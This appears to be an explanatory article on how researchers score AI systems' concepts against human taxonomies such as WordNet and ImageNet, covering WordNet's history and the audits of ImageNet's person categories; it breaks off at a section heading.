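# Whose taxonomy counts as ground truth when AI concepts are checked against human categories

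## What does it mean to check an AI's concepts against human categories?

To check whether an AI system categorizes things as people do, researchers usually take a list or hierarchy of categories that people have written, treat it as correct, and measure how closely the system's answers or internal workings agree with it. The most common choice is WordNet, a lexical database of English, or something built on it, such as the image collection ImageNet. Researchers make these comparisons when they study how language models work, test image classifiers, and work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The result always depends on the chosen categories as well as on the system.

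### The basic terms

A concept is what a person or model uses to treat different things as the same kind of thing. Someone with the concept of a bird can recognise an unfamiliar sparrow as a bird and expect it to fly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, but philosophers still dispute what kind of thing they are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts distinguishes two senses of the word: the mental representation that refers to birds, and the information about birds (typical features, remembered examples, bits of theory) that a person uses to classify them. People use different parts of that information on different occasions, and a hunter and a pet owner think about birds differently, so any single test shows only one use of a concept.

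A category is a named class in a written scheme, such as "dog" or "musician". Categories may not match people's concepts, because people have some concepts they have no word for, and a scheme can include categories that hardly anyone uses in thinking.

A taxonomy arranges categories from general to specific and links each level to the next by the is-a relation, which linguists call hypernymy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) gives the example that every owl is a bird, every bird is an animal, and every animal is an organism. Some taxonomies allow each category exactly one parent, while WordNet allows several. WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning, and its is-a links connect synsets.

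A representation is the pattern of numbers inside a model that stands for an input or a word. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and changes that list at every layer.

Ground truth is the set of answers that researchers treat as correct when they train or score a model, and a reference taxonomy is a taxonomy used as ground truth. Researchers in remote sensing have used the term "ground truth" since the 1960s for measurements taken on the ground to check what an aircraft or satellite recorded. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term is now misleading because people construct every such set of answers by choosing sources, labels and labellers, and they could have chosen differently.

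### Scoring a model's labels

The simplest check uses only the model's answers. A researcher collects items such as photographs, labels each with a category, asks the model to categorize them, and counts how often its answers match the labels.

The resulting accuracy measures agreement with the answer key without testing the key itself, including how finely it divides the world. Högberg and colleagues describe a project whose investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain. It got 74% right. The investigators then grouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes, and a newly trained model reached 92%. Which key is right depends on its use, which here was choosing landing sites for a rover. How much the choice of key matters varies with the task. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, treats a single shared truth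 as a reasonable assumption for recognising objects or handwritten digits, but warns that labellers who disagree about sentiment or toxicity may each be reading the text coherently.

Label scoring also assumes that a right answer comes from having the concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is usually safe with people, because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. An examiner can therefore pick a few questions that only someone who understands will get right. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model may make mistakes that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models, all since superseded, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave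 correct definitions 94.2% of the time, but when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example. Newer models may well do better, but a test written for people still assumes that any mistakes will be the kinds people make.

### Looking for a human concept inside the model

Researchers can also set the answers aside and examine the representations. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that they train on a model's internal numbers. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used probes to find out whether language models register is-a relations:

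1. They drew 1,000 word pairs of each of four kinds from WordNet: a word with a more general one (dog, animal), with a more specific one (dog, beagle), with a synonym and with an antonym. They added 1,000 unrelated pairs.
2. They put each pair into short neutral sentences, ran the sentences through a model, and recorded the numbers at every layer.
3. They trained a probe on 80% of the pairs to name the relation, and tested it on the rest, with no word appearing in both sets.

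On Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the probe identified specific-to-general pairs with 75% accuracy at the best layer. It reached 98% for antonyms.

A concept direction is a close relative of the probe. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the classic case, in which emb(*x*) stands for the list of numbers that a model assigns to the word *x*:

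emb(king) − emb(queen) ≈ emb(man) − emb(woman)

If the equation roughly holds, the shared difference is a direction that stands for gender, and a researcher can add it to other representations to see what changes.

Finding a concept in this way does not show that the model uses it, and may not even show that the concept is there. A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes, and researchers guard against this with control tasks that assign labels at random. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models use the concepts found. They subtracted a direction for "part of France" from the representation of "Paris", added one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now rated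 Germany as the more likely continuation. In Qwen3 14B, they could read off an organism's correct parent category 80% of the time, but similar edits shifted the model's prediction as intended only 12% of the time.

The researcher chooses the categories a probe looks for. Diera and Scherp themselves list this as a limitation of methods that start from human concepts, because a framework imposed in advance may miss what the model has learned. Lee and colleagues recount an example from a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that tried to tell black stones from white ones in the model's representations scored between 62% and 75%. Probes for "my stone" and "your stone" scored 99%, so the representations did contain the information, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

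The concept matched to a neuron also depends on the examples used. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) matched neurons in an image model to human concepts twice, using a different collection of labelled pictures each time. For 69 of 123 neurons, the two collections yielded very different concepts.

### Comparing how concepts are organised

A self-driving car that mistakes a truck for a bus will probably behave sensibly, but one that mistakes a truck for the sky may not. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) use this difference between mistakes to measure whether a model organises its concepts as a human hierarchy does. They assume that a model confuses things it treats as similar, so its uncertainty shows how it groups concepts.

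Their method starts from the probability that the model gives to each specific category. They add these up the hierarchy, so that the value for "flower" is the sum of the values for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. At each level they compute the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ v log v

where *v* runs over the values at that level. If entropy falls sharply from one level to the next, the model's confusion lay within the reference's categories.

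For two of their test pictures, the model split its probability roughly 60/20/20 among three classes, giving about 1.37 bits of entropy. For one picture, the three classes were all trees, so the entropy drops to zero one level up the taxonomy. For the other, the classes, including elephant and mushroom, belonged to three different broad categories, so the entropy stays the same one level up.

This comparison assumes that the hierarchy describes how people organise things. Boggust and colleagues concede that it may not match any individual's mind, but they regard WordNet as a record of "collective English language abstractions". Nava and Wyart make a more modest claim. They adopt WordNet's network as their "operational definition" of semantic hierarchy, so for their study the hierarchy is whatever WordNet contains. But their method needed a tree, so where WordNet gave a category several parents,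 they kept only one, choosing the links that made the tree deepest.

Under a strict hierarchy, every difference also counts as an error. When Sakata and colleagues extracted parent categories from Llama 3.1 8B, they got "cetacean" for the dolphin and then "fish" for the level above. According to their reference, the first is correct and the second is wrong. Zoologists would agree with the reference here, but other cases are less clear.

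### What a score can and cannot settle

A model may have a concept but arrange it differently from the reference taxonomy, just as a child who calls a whale a fish may still be good at recognising whales. Label scores and probes are mostly evidence of whether a model has a concept, while hierarchy comparisons are mostly evidence of how it arranges its concepts. Even establishing that a model has a concept is hard. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk in cognitive science, points to the tests that scientists have devised for animals, infants and patients with brain injuries, but suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

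Measuring the model cannshow whether the reference taxonomy deserves its authority, because scoring takes the taxonomy as given. Judging that requires evidence about who made the taxonomy and why, whether people share its categories, and whether anything in the world supports them.

How much a faulty taxonomy matters depends on how researchers use it. Boggust and colleagues use a taxonomy to report where a model's confusions fall, without changing the model. If the taxonomy is faulty, the report is misleading, but a later researcher can redo it with a better taxonomy. Other researchers train the model towards a taxonomy, as in *Learning Hierarchical Knowledge in Text-Rich Networks with Taxonomy-Informed Representation Learning* (2026). Its example hierarchy of computer science puts "Natural Language Understanding" close to "Natural Language Generation" and far from "Recommender Systems".

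A model trained on faulty labels learns their faults. Högberg and colleagues cite a widely used mushroom dataset whose compiler labeled species of unknown edibility "poisonous" and kept no record of which ones they were. Treating unknown species as poisonous is prudent for anyone picking mushrooms, but a model trained on the dataset learns to put them in the same category as species known to be poisonous. Scoring the model against the same labels would not reveal the problem, because its predictions would match them.

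Alignment researchers have a particular reason to want a concept-level alignment target, meaning the set of concepts and relations between them that an AI system is meant to share. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people cannot give a system their values while it understands the words differently. They cite a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian because it had no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A concept-level target would give developers something to aim at and test before they turn to values.

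### The tomato under several schemes

Botanists classify a tomato as a fruit because it is the part of the plant that holds the seeds, while cooks treat it as a vegetable. Merriam-Webster's definition of *tomato* includes both, describing a berry that people eat "raw or cooked as a vegetable".

The US tariff act of 1883 put a 10% duty on imported vegetables and let fruit in free, so the classification of tomatoes affected what importers paid. John Nix and three other members of his family, who had imported tomatoes from the West Indies in 1886, sued Edward Hedden, the customs collector at the port of New York, to recover the duty. Their lawyer read dictionary definitions of "fruit" and "vegetables" to the trial court, but they lost, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). Justice Horace Gray's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, grants that tomatoes are botanically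 "the fruit of a vine". But the words of the act had no special meaning in trade, so Gray gave them their ordinary meaning. In "the common language of the people", a tomato is a vegetable, eaten with the main part of dinner and not as dessert. Gray admitted the dictionaries only as "aids to the memory and understanding of the court", which meant they could remind the judges how people talk but had no authority beyond that.

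WordNet classifies the tomato as a vegetable, as cooks do, but not consistently. The *tomato.n.01* page in BEHAVIOR, a Stanford knowledge base of household objects that uses WordNet's synsets, describes the tomato as a "pulpy fruit eaten as a vegetable" and gives its parent as "solanaceous vegetable". ConceptNet, an open network of word relations that draws partly on WordNet, places *solanaceous vegetable* under "vegetable". But Open English Wordnet defines *solanaceous vegetable* as "any of several fruits" of the nightshade family, and ConceptNet also puts the potato, a tuber, in that category. ConceptNet's *tomato* entry lists the tomato as a type of fruit, vegetable, herb and software.

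Suppose that a researcher asks a language model what a tomato is, and it answers "a vegetable". The mark depends on the key, as it would for "a fruit":

| Reference | Category for the tomato | Mark for "a vegetable" | Mark for "a fruit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botany | Fruit | Wrong | Right |
| Cooking | Vegetable | Right | Wrong |
| US tariff act of 1883, as the Court read it | Vegetable | Right | Wrong |
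| WordNet's is-a links | Solanaceous vegetable, then vegetable | Right | Wrong |
| ConceptNet | Fruit, vegetable, herb, software | Right | Right |

The other checks depend on the same choice. A researcher who trains a probe for "fruit" on a botanist's examples will include cucumbers and beans, and one who uses a cook's examples will leave them out. The choice also affects the hierarchy comparison. If an image model assigns a picture of a tomato 60% to tomato, 20% to cucumber and 20% to apple, its output has 1.37 bits of uncertainty. In the botanist's scheme all three are fruit, so that uncertainty disappears one level up. In the cook's scheme the output becomes 80% vegetable and 20% fruit, and 0.72 bits remain. By this measure, the same output matches the cook's scheme only about half as well as the botanist's.

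## Where did WordNet come from, and how did it become a yardstick for AI?

A group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University, led by the psychologist George Miller, began work on WordNet in 1985. They wanted to let people search a dictionary by meaning instead of spelling, and expected their system to work alongside an ordinary dictionary on a computer. The project soon became more ambitious. In *WordNet*, Miller, Fellbaum and colleagues (1988) described it as a reference system based on "theories of lexical memory", the way people store words in their minds.

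The group was also dissatisfied with its own field, where psychologists would propose a hypothesis about word memory, illustrate it with fifty or a hundred words, and leave readers to extend it to the rest of the language. In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) explain that they built WordNet partly to test such hypotheses on the whole common vocabulary. When they wrote, it held about 95,600 words and phrases, sorted into some 70,100 meanings.

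### A disputed theory of memory

The main hypothesis behind WordNet's nouns was that people store nouns in a hierarchy and keep each fact at the most general level where it holds. Allan Collins and Ross Quillian had tested this in 1969 by timing how long people took to confirm sentences. People confirmed "A canary can sing" faster than "A canary can fly", and took longest over "A canary has skin". Collins and Quillian concluded that people store singing with canaries, flying with birds and skin with animals, and need time to move between levels.

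Later experiments did not fit this idea. People are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that an ostrich is, although both are one step below "bird". They are also quicker to confirm that animals can move than that animals have ears, although both facts belong to the same level. Many psychologists concluded that memory for nouns does not work as Quillian had proposed. Miller kept the hierarchy but rejected the timings as a measure of it, suggesting that they might reflect how people use words rather than what the words mean.

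With that reply, the hypothesis survives but loses the best-known experiment in its favour. Miller relied more on how people talk. After hearing "He owned a rifle", people take "the gun" to mean the same object, and they find "A rifle is safer than a gun" absurd. Such examples are good evidence that English speakers know a rifle is a gun, but much weaker evidence for a hierarchy a dozen levels deep.

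The group drew on existing reference works for WordNet's contents. Jarmasz (2003), in *Roget's Thesaurus as a Lexical Resource for Natural Language Processing*, lists the Brown Corpus (a million-word sample of American English), two books of synonyms, the 1977 edition of *Roget's International Thesaurus*, and COMLEX, a dictionary for computers. Graduate students hired part-time wrote many of the files. Jarmasz was promoting a rival to WordNet and had a reason to stress this, but Miller and colleagues also credit the thesauri. Boggust and colleagues' view of WordNet as a record of the English language's collective abstractions is generous, because a small group at one American university arranged the words that English speakers supplied.

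### From bronco to entity

The synset {board, plank} stands for one meaning of "board", and {board, committee} for another. When no synonym will do, the lexicographer adds a short explanation in brackets, called a gloss, as in {board, (a person's meals, provided regularly for money)}. The makers assumed a reader who knew English and only needed to tell one meaning from another. They did not intend synsets or glosses to teach anyone a concept, and wrote that synsets "merely signify that the concepts exist".

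WordNet's rule is to add an is-a link from a category *x* up to a category *y* if native speakers accept the sentence "An *x* is a kind of *y*". Lexicographers entered these upward links by hand, and a program called the Grinder added the matching downward ones. The Grinder also checked the files for errors of form but could not check whether a link was true.

Here is the chain above "bronco" in the 1993 account. The last column shows how many senses the Collins dictionary listed for each noun. WordNet's makers used this count as a rough measure of how familiar a word is, because common words tend to have more senses.

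| Level | Category | Senses in Collins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bronco | 1 |
| 2 | mustang | 1 |
| 3 | pony | 5 |
| 4 | horse | 14 |
| 5 | equine | 0 |
| 6 | odd-toed ungulate | 0 |
| 7 | placental mammal | 0 |
| 8 | mammal | 1 |
| 9 | vertebrate | 1 |
| 10 | chordate | 1 |
| 11 | animal | 4 |
| 12 | organism | 2 |
| 13 | entity | 3 |

Dropping every word above "bronco" with a count of 0 or 1 shortens the chain to bronco, pony, horse, animal, organism, entity. Miller and colleagues thought this version was "much closer to what a layman would expect", so they knew that most words in the long chain were technical terms. A language model that went straight from "horse" to "animal" would match the layman's version but skip six of WordNet's levels.

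Some WordNet categories exist mainly to keep the hierarchy consistent. Each category inherits the features of those above it, so listing wheels as a part of vehicles would have implied that sleds have wheels. The lexicographers avoided this by creating a synset for "wheeled vehicle".

### The makers' own doubts

Miller had serious doubts about putting all nouns under a single top category. He wrote that "entity" could in principle go above every other noun, but that such abstract categories carry little meaning and it was "doubtful that people could even agree on appropriate words to express them". He preferred to divide the nouns among 25 hierarchies, each with its own top category, such as "animal", "artifact", "food", "motive" or "person".

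The 25 categories were based on the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's analysis of which adjectives can go with which nouns. A canary can be hungry, for example, but people can call it generous only as a metaphor, because generosity is not a feature of animals in general. The division also gave each lexicographer a file of manageable size. Miller acknowledged that other lists were possible, writing that "different workers make different choices."

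Later versions moved towards the single hierarchy that Miller had thought nearly empty at the top. Jarmasz counted nine top categories in WordNet 1.7.1. In WordNet 3.1, all 82,192 noun meanings descend from "entity", with "abstraction", "physical entity" and "thing" directly below it. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (Georgiev and Georgiev, 2025) uses this version to analyse conversations between designers. A single root helps in measuring the distance between words because it gives any two nouns a common ancestor. For "workspace" and "yellow", the closest is "entity" itself. But having a single root doesn't resolve Miller's doubt about whether people share the top categories.

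WordNet's makers were also unsure how to classify things that have both a structure and a use. A ribbon is structurally a strip of cloth but is used as an adornment, so WordNet gave it two parents. Miller considered replacing some of these double links with links from nouns to verbs, such as from "ribbon" to "adorn", and said it was not obvious which arrangement better reflected how people think. Nava and Wyart chose a single parent in such cases by depth alone.

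### What the ontologists objected to

In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things that exist and how they are related. Ontology builders hold is-a links to a stricter standard than ordinary speech because programs draw conclusions from them. As more researchers began to use WordNet as an ontology, Gangemi, Guarino and Oltramari (2001) examined its top levels in *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies*, using principles from OntoClean, a method for testing is-a links.

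One OntoClean test separates types from roles. A thing keeps its type, such as "person", for as long as it exists, but it can take on and later drop a role, such as "student". The test rules out placing a type under a role, because if "person" came under "student", everyone who graduated would stop being a person.

WordNet 1.6 broke this rule by placing "person" under "causal agent" as well as "organism". The link to "organism" follows the rule, because an organism is a type. But "causal agent" also contained germicides and drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and those substances can exist without causing anything. "Causal agent" is therefore a role, and "person" should not come under it.

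The capacity to act is plausibly essential to being a person, but using that to justify the link between "person" and "causal agent" changes the meaning of "causal agent" to something that acts intentionally, which excludes the germicides. The ontologists' remedy was to drop the link.

WordNet also mixed kinds with individuals. Jarmasz shows that version 1.7.1 listed Lawrence of Arabia and Juan Perón among the kinds of soldier, alongside infantrymen and paratroopers. Miller himself worked on fixing this. In *WordNet Nouns*, he and Hristea point out that one can sensibly say that women are numerous, but not that "Rosa Parks is numerous". They proposed a way to mark the difference, and they report in *Towards Building a WordNet Noun Ontology* that WordNet 2.1 adopted it.

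WordNet can still describe English well despite these faults, because a link can reflect how people talk and still fail an ontologist's test. The faults matter when a researcher treats every link as a fact that a model should reproduce. For example, a researcher who scored a model against version 1.7.1 would have marked the model wrong for denying that Lawrence of Arabia is a kind of soldier.

### The missing everyday level

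People can name the same object at many levels, but they usually favour one, which Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues called the basic level in 1976. As Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020) recount in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, people who saw a picture of a golden delicious called it an apple, not a fruit or a golden delicious. They were also quicker to confirm that something was a chair than that it was furniture. They could list many more properties for "car" than for "vehicle", but few extra ones for "sports car".

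WordNet's makers discussed this research but did not mark the basic level. One difficulty was that most of a category's distinguishing features are supposed to attach at the basic level, and WordNet recorded few features. The lexicographers had coded links for parts, such as a canary's beak, but not for attributes, such as being yellow, or functions, such as singing. The is-a links cannot identify the basic level because they look the same at every level, and counting levels does not work because the basic level lies at different depths in different branches.

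WordNet's synset for "cat" sits above both "house cat" and "big cat", although Miller acknowledged that most people think first of the house cat. He left readers to work out from their general knowledge of language when "cat" means a pet.

The familiarity counts do offer a clue to the basic level. "Horse" has by far the most senses in the bronco chain, and psychologists have often observed that basic-level words are short and have many senses. Hollink and colleagues tested whether a program could find the basic level from such clues. Annotators labelled 518 noun synsets from three domains as basic or not, and the researchers trained a classifier on features such as word length, number of senses, gloss length and frequency in books. The classifier identified the basic level accurately within a single domain, but the researchers concluded that its performance across domains still needed improvement.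 The labels also relied on annotators' judgments rather than response times, which Rosch had measured.

The omission creates a problem for researchers who score image models. According to WordNet's links, "golden delicious", "apple" and "fruit" are all correct for the same picture. If only "golden delicious" counts as correct, a model is marked wrong for answering "apple", the name most people would use.

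### Why researchers adopted it anyway

The first version of WordNet came out in 1991, and Miller's *WordNet* (1995) introduced it to computer scientists in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. By 2003, according to Jarmasz, people used this model of human memory almost exclusively to process language by computer. They used it to identify the sense of a word in a text, measure how similar two words were, expand search queries and summarise documents.

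WordNet's availability had a lot to do with its adoption. Graeme Hirst and David St-Onge, for example, wanted to trace chains of related words through a text, a method Hirst and Jane Morris had first worked out by hand with *Roget's Thesaurus*. They could not license a recent edition for use on a computer, and the free 1911 edition lacked the index they needed and much modern vocabulary. So they adapted the method to WordNet, which was free and already in a form programs could use.

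*Roget's* would have been a different yardstick. It groups words by topic, so the noun "bank" and the verb "invest" appear together under "Lending", a connection that WordNet's links could not express. Its main classes are abstract relations, space, matter, intellect, volition and emotion. Jarmasz found that the 1987 Penguin edition and WordNet 1.7.1 shared only 32% of their words and phrases. That figure compares vocabularies, not concepts, but it shows how much two broad descriptions of English can differ. Researchers did not base their choice of WordNet on a test showing that its categories were the closest to people's.

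### How ImageNet took over the hierarchy

WordNet became a standard for computer vision through a meeting at Princeton. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li joined the faculty in 2007 and met Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had helped build WordNet. According to *Lines of Sight*, a history of ImageNet by Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), Fellbaum told Li about an earlier plan to give every word in WordNet one picture. Fellbaum's team had abandoned it because the task was too large. Li took over the name, ImageNet, and set out to collect many pictures for each noun.

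Li and her students worked in three steps:

1. They chose synsets from WordNet's nouns and kept the is-a links between them.
2. They entered queries based on those synsets into several image search engines and downloaded the results. They also took pictures from photo-sharing sites such as Flickr.
3. They hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check whether each picture showed what the synset named.

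*ImageNet*, the 2009 paper that introduced the collection, describes 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets from 12 branches of the hierarchy, or about 600 images per synset. The collection later grew much larger. Hanna and colleagues report 14 million images and 20,000 categories, although they attribute those figures to the first version.

In the third step, workers judged only whether the target concept was present in a picture. If a search for "tomato" returned a picture of a red pepper, a worker could reject it, which was useful because search engines return many irrelevant pictures. But a worker who thought tomatoes were fruit could not record that by answering yes or no. Once workers confirmed that a picture showed a tomato, WordNet's links also classified it as a picture of a vegetable, though nobody had asked the workers about vegetables.

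Workers answering the question also couldn't say whether a category was worth having, whether it overlapped with another, or whether they would have chosen the name "tomato" for the picture themselves. Their millions of confirmations are therefore evidence that the pictures fit their labels, but not that the workers would have sorted the pictures into those categories or arranged them in that hierarchy.

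Hanna and colleagues' history suggests why Li's team left these matters alone. Li saw manual labour as the obstacle in computer vision. Researchers had to design by hand the components that recognised each visual pattern, such as a cat's pointed ears, and Li wanted enough data to make the work more automatic. WordNet, search engines and Mechanical Turk each removed part of the labour of collecting that data. WordNet gave the team thousands of categories, already named and arranged, before it downloaded any pictures. Senior colleagues had told Li that the project was too ambitious for a junior professor, and she had failed to win federal funding for it. Designing a new classification would have made the project even larger.

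This explains the choice but doesn't show that the categories suited pictures. Miller's group had chosen categories because English has words for them, and had tested links by whether a sentence sounded right. Neither criterion concerns what a camera can capture. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers have paid much more attention to biased contents in datasets than to the histories and values behind them. They propose tracing how and why people made each dataset. ImageNet's history leads back to a theory of memory that psychologists disputed.

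The categories ImageNet took from WordNet gained their authority through a competition. From 2010, Li's team invited researchers to train models on ImageNet pictures and predict the labels of a separate test set. The most accurate entry won. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto won by an unprecedented margin with AlexNet, a neural network, which is a program that learns visual patterns from examples. Their success brought neural networks back to the centre of AI research and made ImageNet the field's most important benchmark. Researchers now had a strong reason to make their models agree with WordNet's categories, whatever they thought of them.

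### Who can change an entry

At first, only the lexicographers at Princeton could change WordNet, by editing the source files and rerunning the Grinder. Princeton still hosts WordNet, but contributors working under the Global WordNet Association now revise it as Open English Wordnet, an open-source successor. Anyone can propose a correction on GitHub, and the maintainers decide whether to include it in a later release. This makes entries much easier to challenge, but the people who do so are volunteers interested in wordnets, not a representative sample of English speakers.

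A correction in the successor does not change WordNet 3.1, which Georgiev and Georgiev still used in 2025, or any dataset that researchers built from an earlier version. The makers of each dataset have to revise it themselves. ImageNet's makers have revised its categories of people, which critics had found "highly problematic", according to Luccioni and Crawford's *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (2024).

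## What did audits of ImageNet's categories of people find?

Many of the nouns that ImageNet's makers took from WordNet are words for people. The full collection had 2,832 categories in its person subtree, the part of the hierarchy under "person", which held about 8% of its 14 million pictures. Some of the category names were slurs. A dictionary has good reason to list slurs, since readers may need to look them up, but ImageNet's makers used them to label photographs of real people, who had not agreed to it.

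ImageNet's categories of people drew little attention for a decade, because most researchers used only the 1,000 categories from the annual competition, and just three of those are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. When critics and ImageNet's makers examined the rest, both wanted the worst categories removed, but they disagreed about the cause of the problem. The makers blamed the vocabulary they had taken from WordNet, which they thought they could repair, while the critics thought it was a mistake to try to read people's identities from pictures at all.

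### *Excavating AI* and ImageNet Roulette

In September 2019, the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published the essay *Excavating AI* to accompany an exhibition in Milan. They had spent two years looking through hundreds of image collections that researchers use to train AI. They examined what the makers of each collection had assumed in its taxonomy, its individual categories and its labelled pictures.

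Crawford and Paglen found problems in ImageNet's taxonomy, its categories and its labeled images. The taxonomy placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", and "bisexual" under "sensualist". Both links fail WordNet's own test because few native speakers would accept them. The categories included "bad person", "hypocrite", "loser" and "kleptomaniac", along with many for race and nationality. A child wearing sunglasses was labeled "failure, loser", and a woman asleep on a plane was labeled "snob". Crawford and Paglen chose striking cases, so their examples don't show how common such labels were.

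To show what a model would learn from these labels, Paglen's studio built ImageNet Roulette, a website where people could upload photographs of themselves. A face detector found faces and passed them to a neural network trained only on ImageNet's categories of people. The site returned the picture with a box around the face and a label. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reports that the site labelled an editor at the Verge a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant". One Black user reported that the site returned only racial terms, some antiquated, whatever the picture.

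The site showed that a model can learn these categories and apply them to strangers. It did not show that any system in ordinary use did so, because Roulette's network could output only these categories, and researchers normally used ImageNet to recognise objects. Crawford and Paglen said the offensive results were "by design", and Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project a "provocation".

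More broadly, Crawford and Paglen compare ImageNet to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces and bodies. A model can learn to recognise debtors from photographs only if debtors share some visible feature, and they don't. ImageNet even had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, a difference in rank that a photograph doesn't show. If this argument is right, deleting the slurs removes only the most visible part of the problem.

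Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, accuses Crawford and Paglen of lumping together collections that have little in common. He had helped to make one of their main examples, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen described it as a training set that assumed faces reveal true emotions. Lyons replies that his team made it for research on how people perceive expressions, and never claimed that the women felt the emotions they posed. The women had agreed only to research use, yet Crawford and Paglen's exhibition showed their faces publicly. Lyons has a stake in the dispute, but his corrections are fair, and they weaken the essay's claims about training sets in general. They do not affect its findings about ImageNet, whose labels Lyons himself calls "bizarre and demeaning".

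### The makers' own audit

ImageNet's makers had been looking for such problems since September 2018. In January 2019 they blocked downloads of the full collection, and Crawford and Paglen noticed pictures of people starting to disappear from the site. The team announced its findings on 17 September 2019, five days after the Milan exhibition opened. The audit was a year old by then, although Ruiz's headline presents the clean-up as a response to the art project.

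In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) describe two tests, the first of the category names. ImageNet's original builders had dropped any category whose WordNet definition included the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur", but this missed insults that WordNet's lexicographers hadn't marked. So Yang and colleagues asked 12 graduate students in their department to read each category's name and definition and give it one of three grades.

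"Offensive" meant the name was insulting in any context, as a racial slur is. "Sensitive" meant the word could offend when someone applied it inappropriately, though it was not an insult in itself. The instructions listed "Asian", "Christian", "Woman" and "thief" as examples. Everything else was "safe". The students were to flag any category they had doubts about and to ignore whether a picture could show it.

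They flagged 1,593 categories, which held 600,040 pictures, as "unsafe". Ruiz reports that 438 were offensive and 1,155 were sensitive. So nearly three-quarters had names that were not insults in themselves, such as "orphan", "theist" and "Zen Buddhist".

Twelve students from one department are a small panel for deciding which words offend. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that people's reactions to a word depend on the context and on their own gender and race. But the instructions favoured wrongly deleting a category over wrongly keeping one, and an image collection loses little without "crossover voter", another of the categories the students flagged. The team also planned to let website visitors report categories the students had missed.

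The second test covered the 1,239 categories that the students had passed. Psychologists call a word imageable if it easily brings a picture to mind. Yang and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate each category from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). They discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on 20 categories with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "agnostic", and averaged the rest, about nine ratings per category. "Rock star" scored 4.86, "job candidate" 2.64 and "hobbyist" 1.20. Only 158 categories reached the researchers' cut-off of 4.

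| Stage | Who judged | Categories rejected | Categories left | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original person subtree | – | – | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Offensive or sensitive name | 12 graduate students | 1,593 | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Hard to picture | Mechanical Turk workers | 1,081 | 158 | 133,697 |

When the team built ImageNet, workers confirmed that the pictures in all these categories matched their labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that so many categories passed this check because people tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows a particular thing, and because search engines return the most distinctive pictures for any query. For "Bahamian", ImageNet had mostly pictures of people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. ImageNet kept those pictures because the workers could agree on them.

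Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to sort pictures into 143 of the safe categories. It got 89% right on "ancient", which WordNet defines as a person who lived in ancient times, long before photography. The search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts, some workers had approved them without reading the definition, and the network had learned to recognise the artefacts. The network got only 40% right on "bridegroom", which workers had rated a perfect 5 for imageability, mainly because ImageNet had a second bridegroom category with a slightly different definition. High accuracy on a category is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the concept the category is named after, and low accuracy may be due to flaws in the categories.

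The imageability ratings also had problems. "Daughter" scored 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although nothing in a picture separates a daughter from any other girl or woman. Yang and colleagues suspect that raters thought of their own daughters and sisters. Raters also gave low scores to words they didn't know. "Cotter", which means a Scottish Highland peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. The researchers had borrowed a measure of how easily a word prompts a mental image, but they needed to measure how well a photograph can show that the word applies. They acknowledge this and call their ratings "not the final solution".

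They also had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in 13,900 of the remaining pictures. On average, only 6.2% of a category's pictures showed someone with dark skin. They decided not to publish these labels for individual pictures, because a wrong guess about gender or skin colour could distress the person photographed. Instead, they proposed a tool that would balance a category by removing some pictures of the over-represented group.

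The makers released the cleaned collection in 2021, without the categories that were unsafe or hard to picture. ImageNet (2021) gives the number removed as 2,702, but the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has 2,674 fewer categories than the original, which is the number the audit's figures imply.

### The same words in other collections

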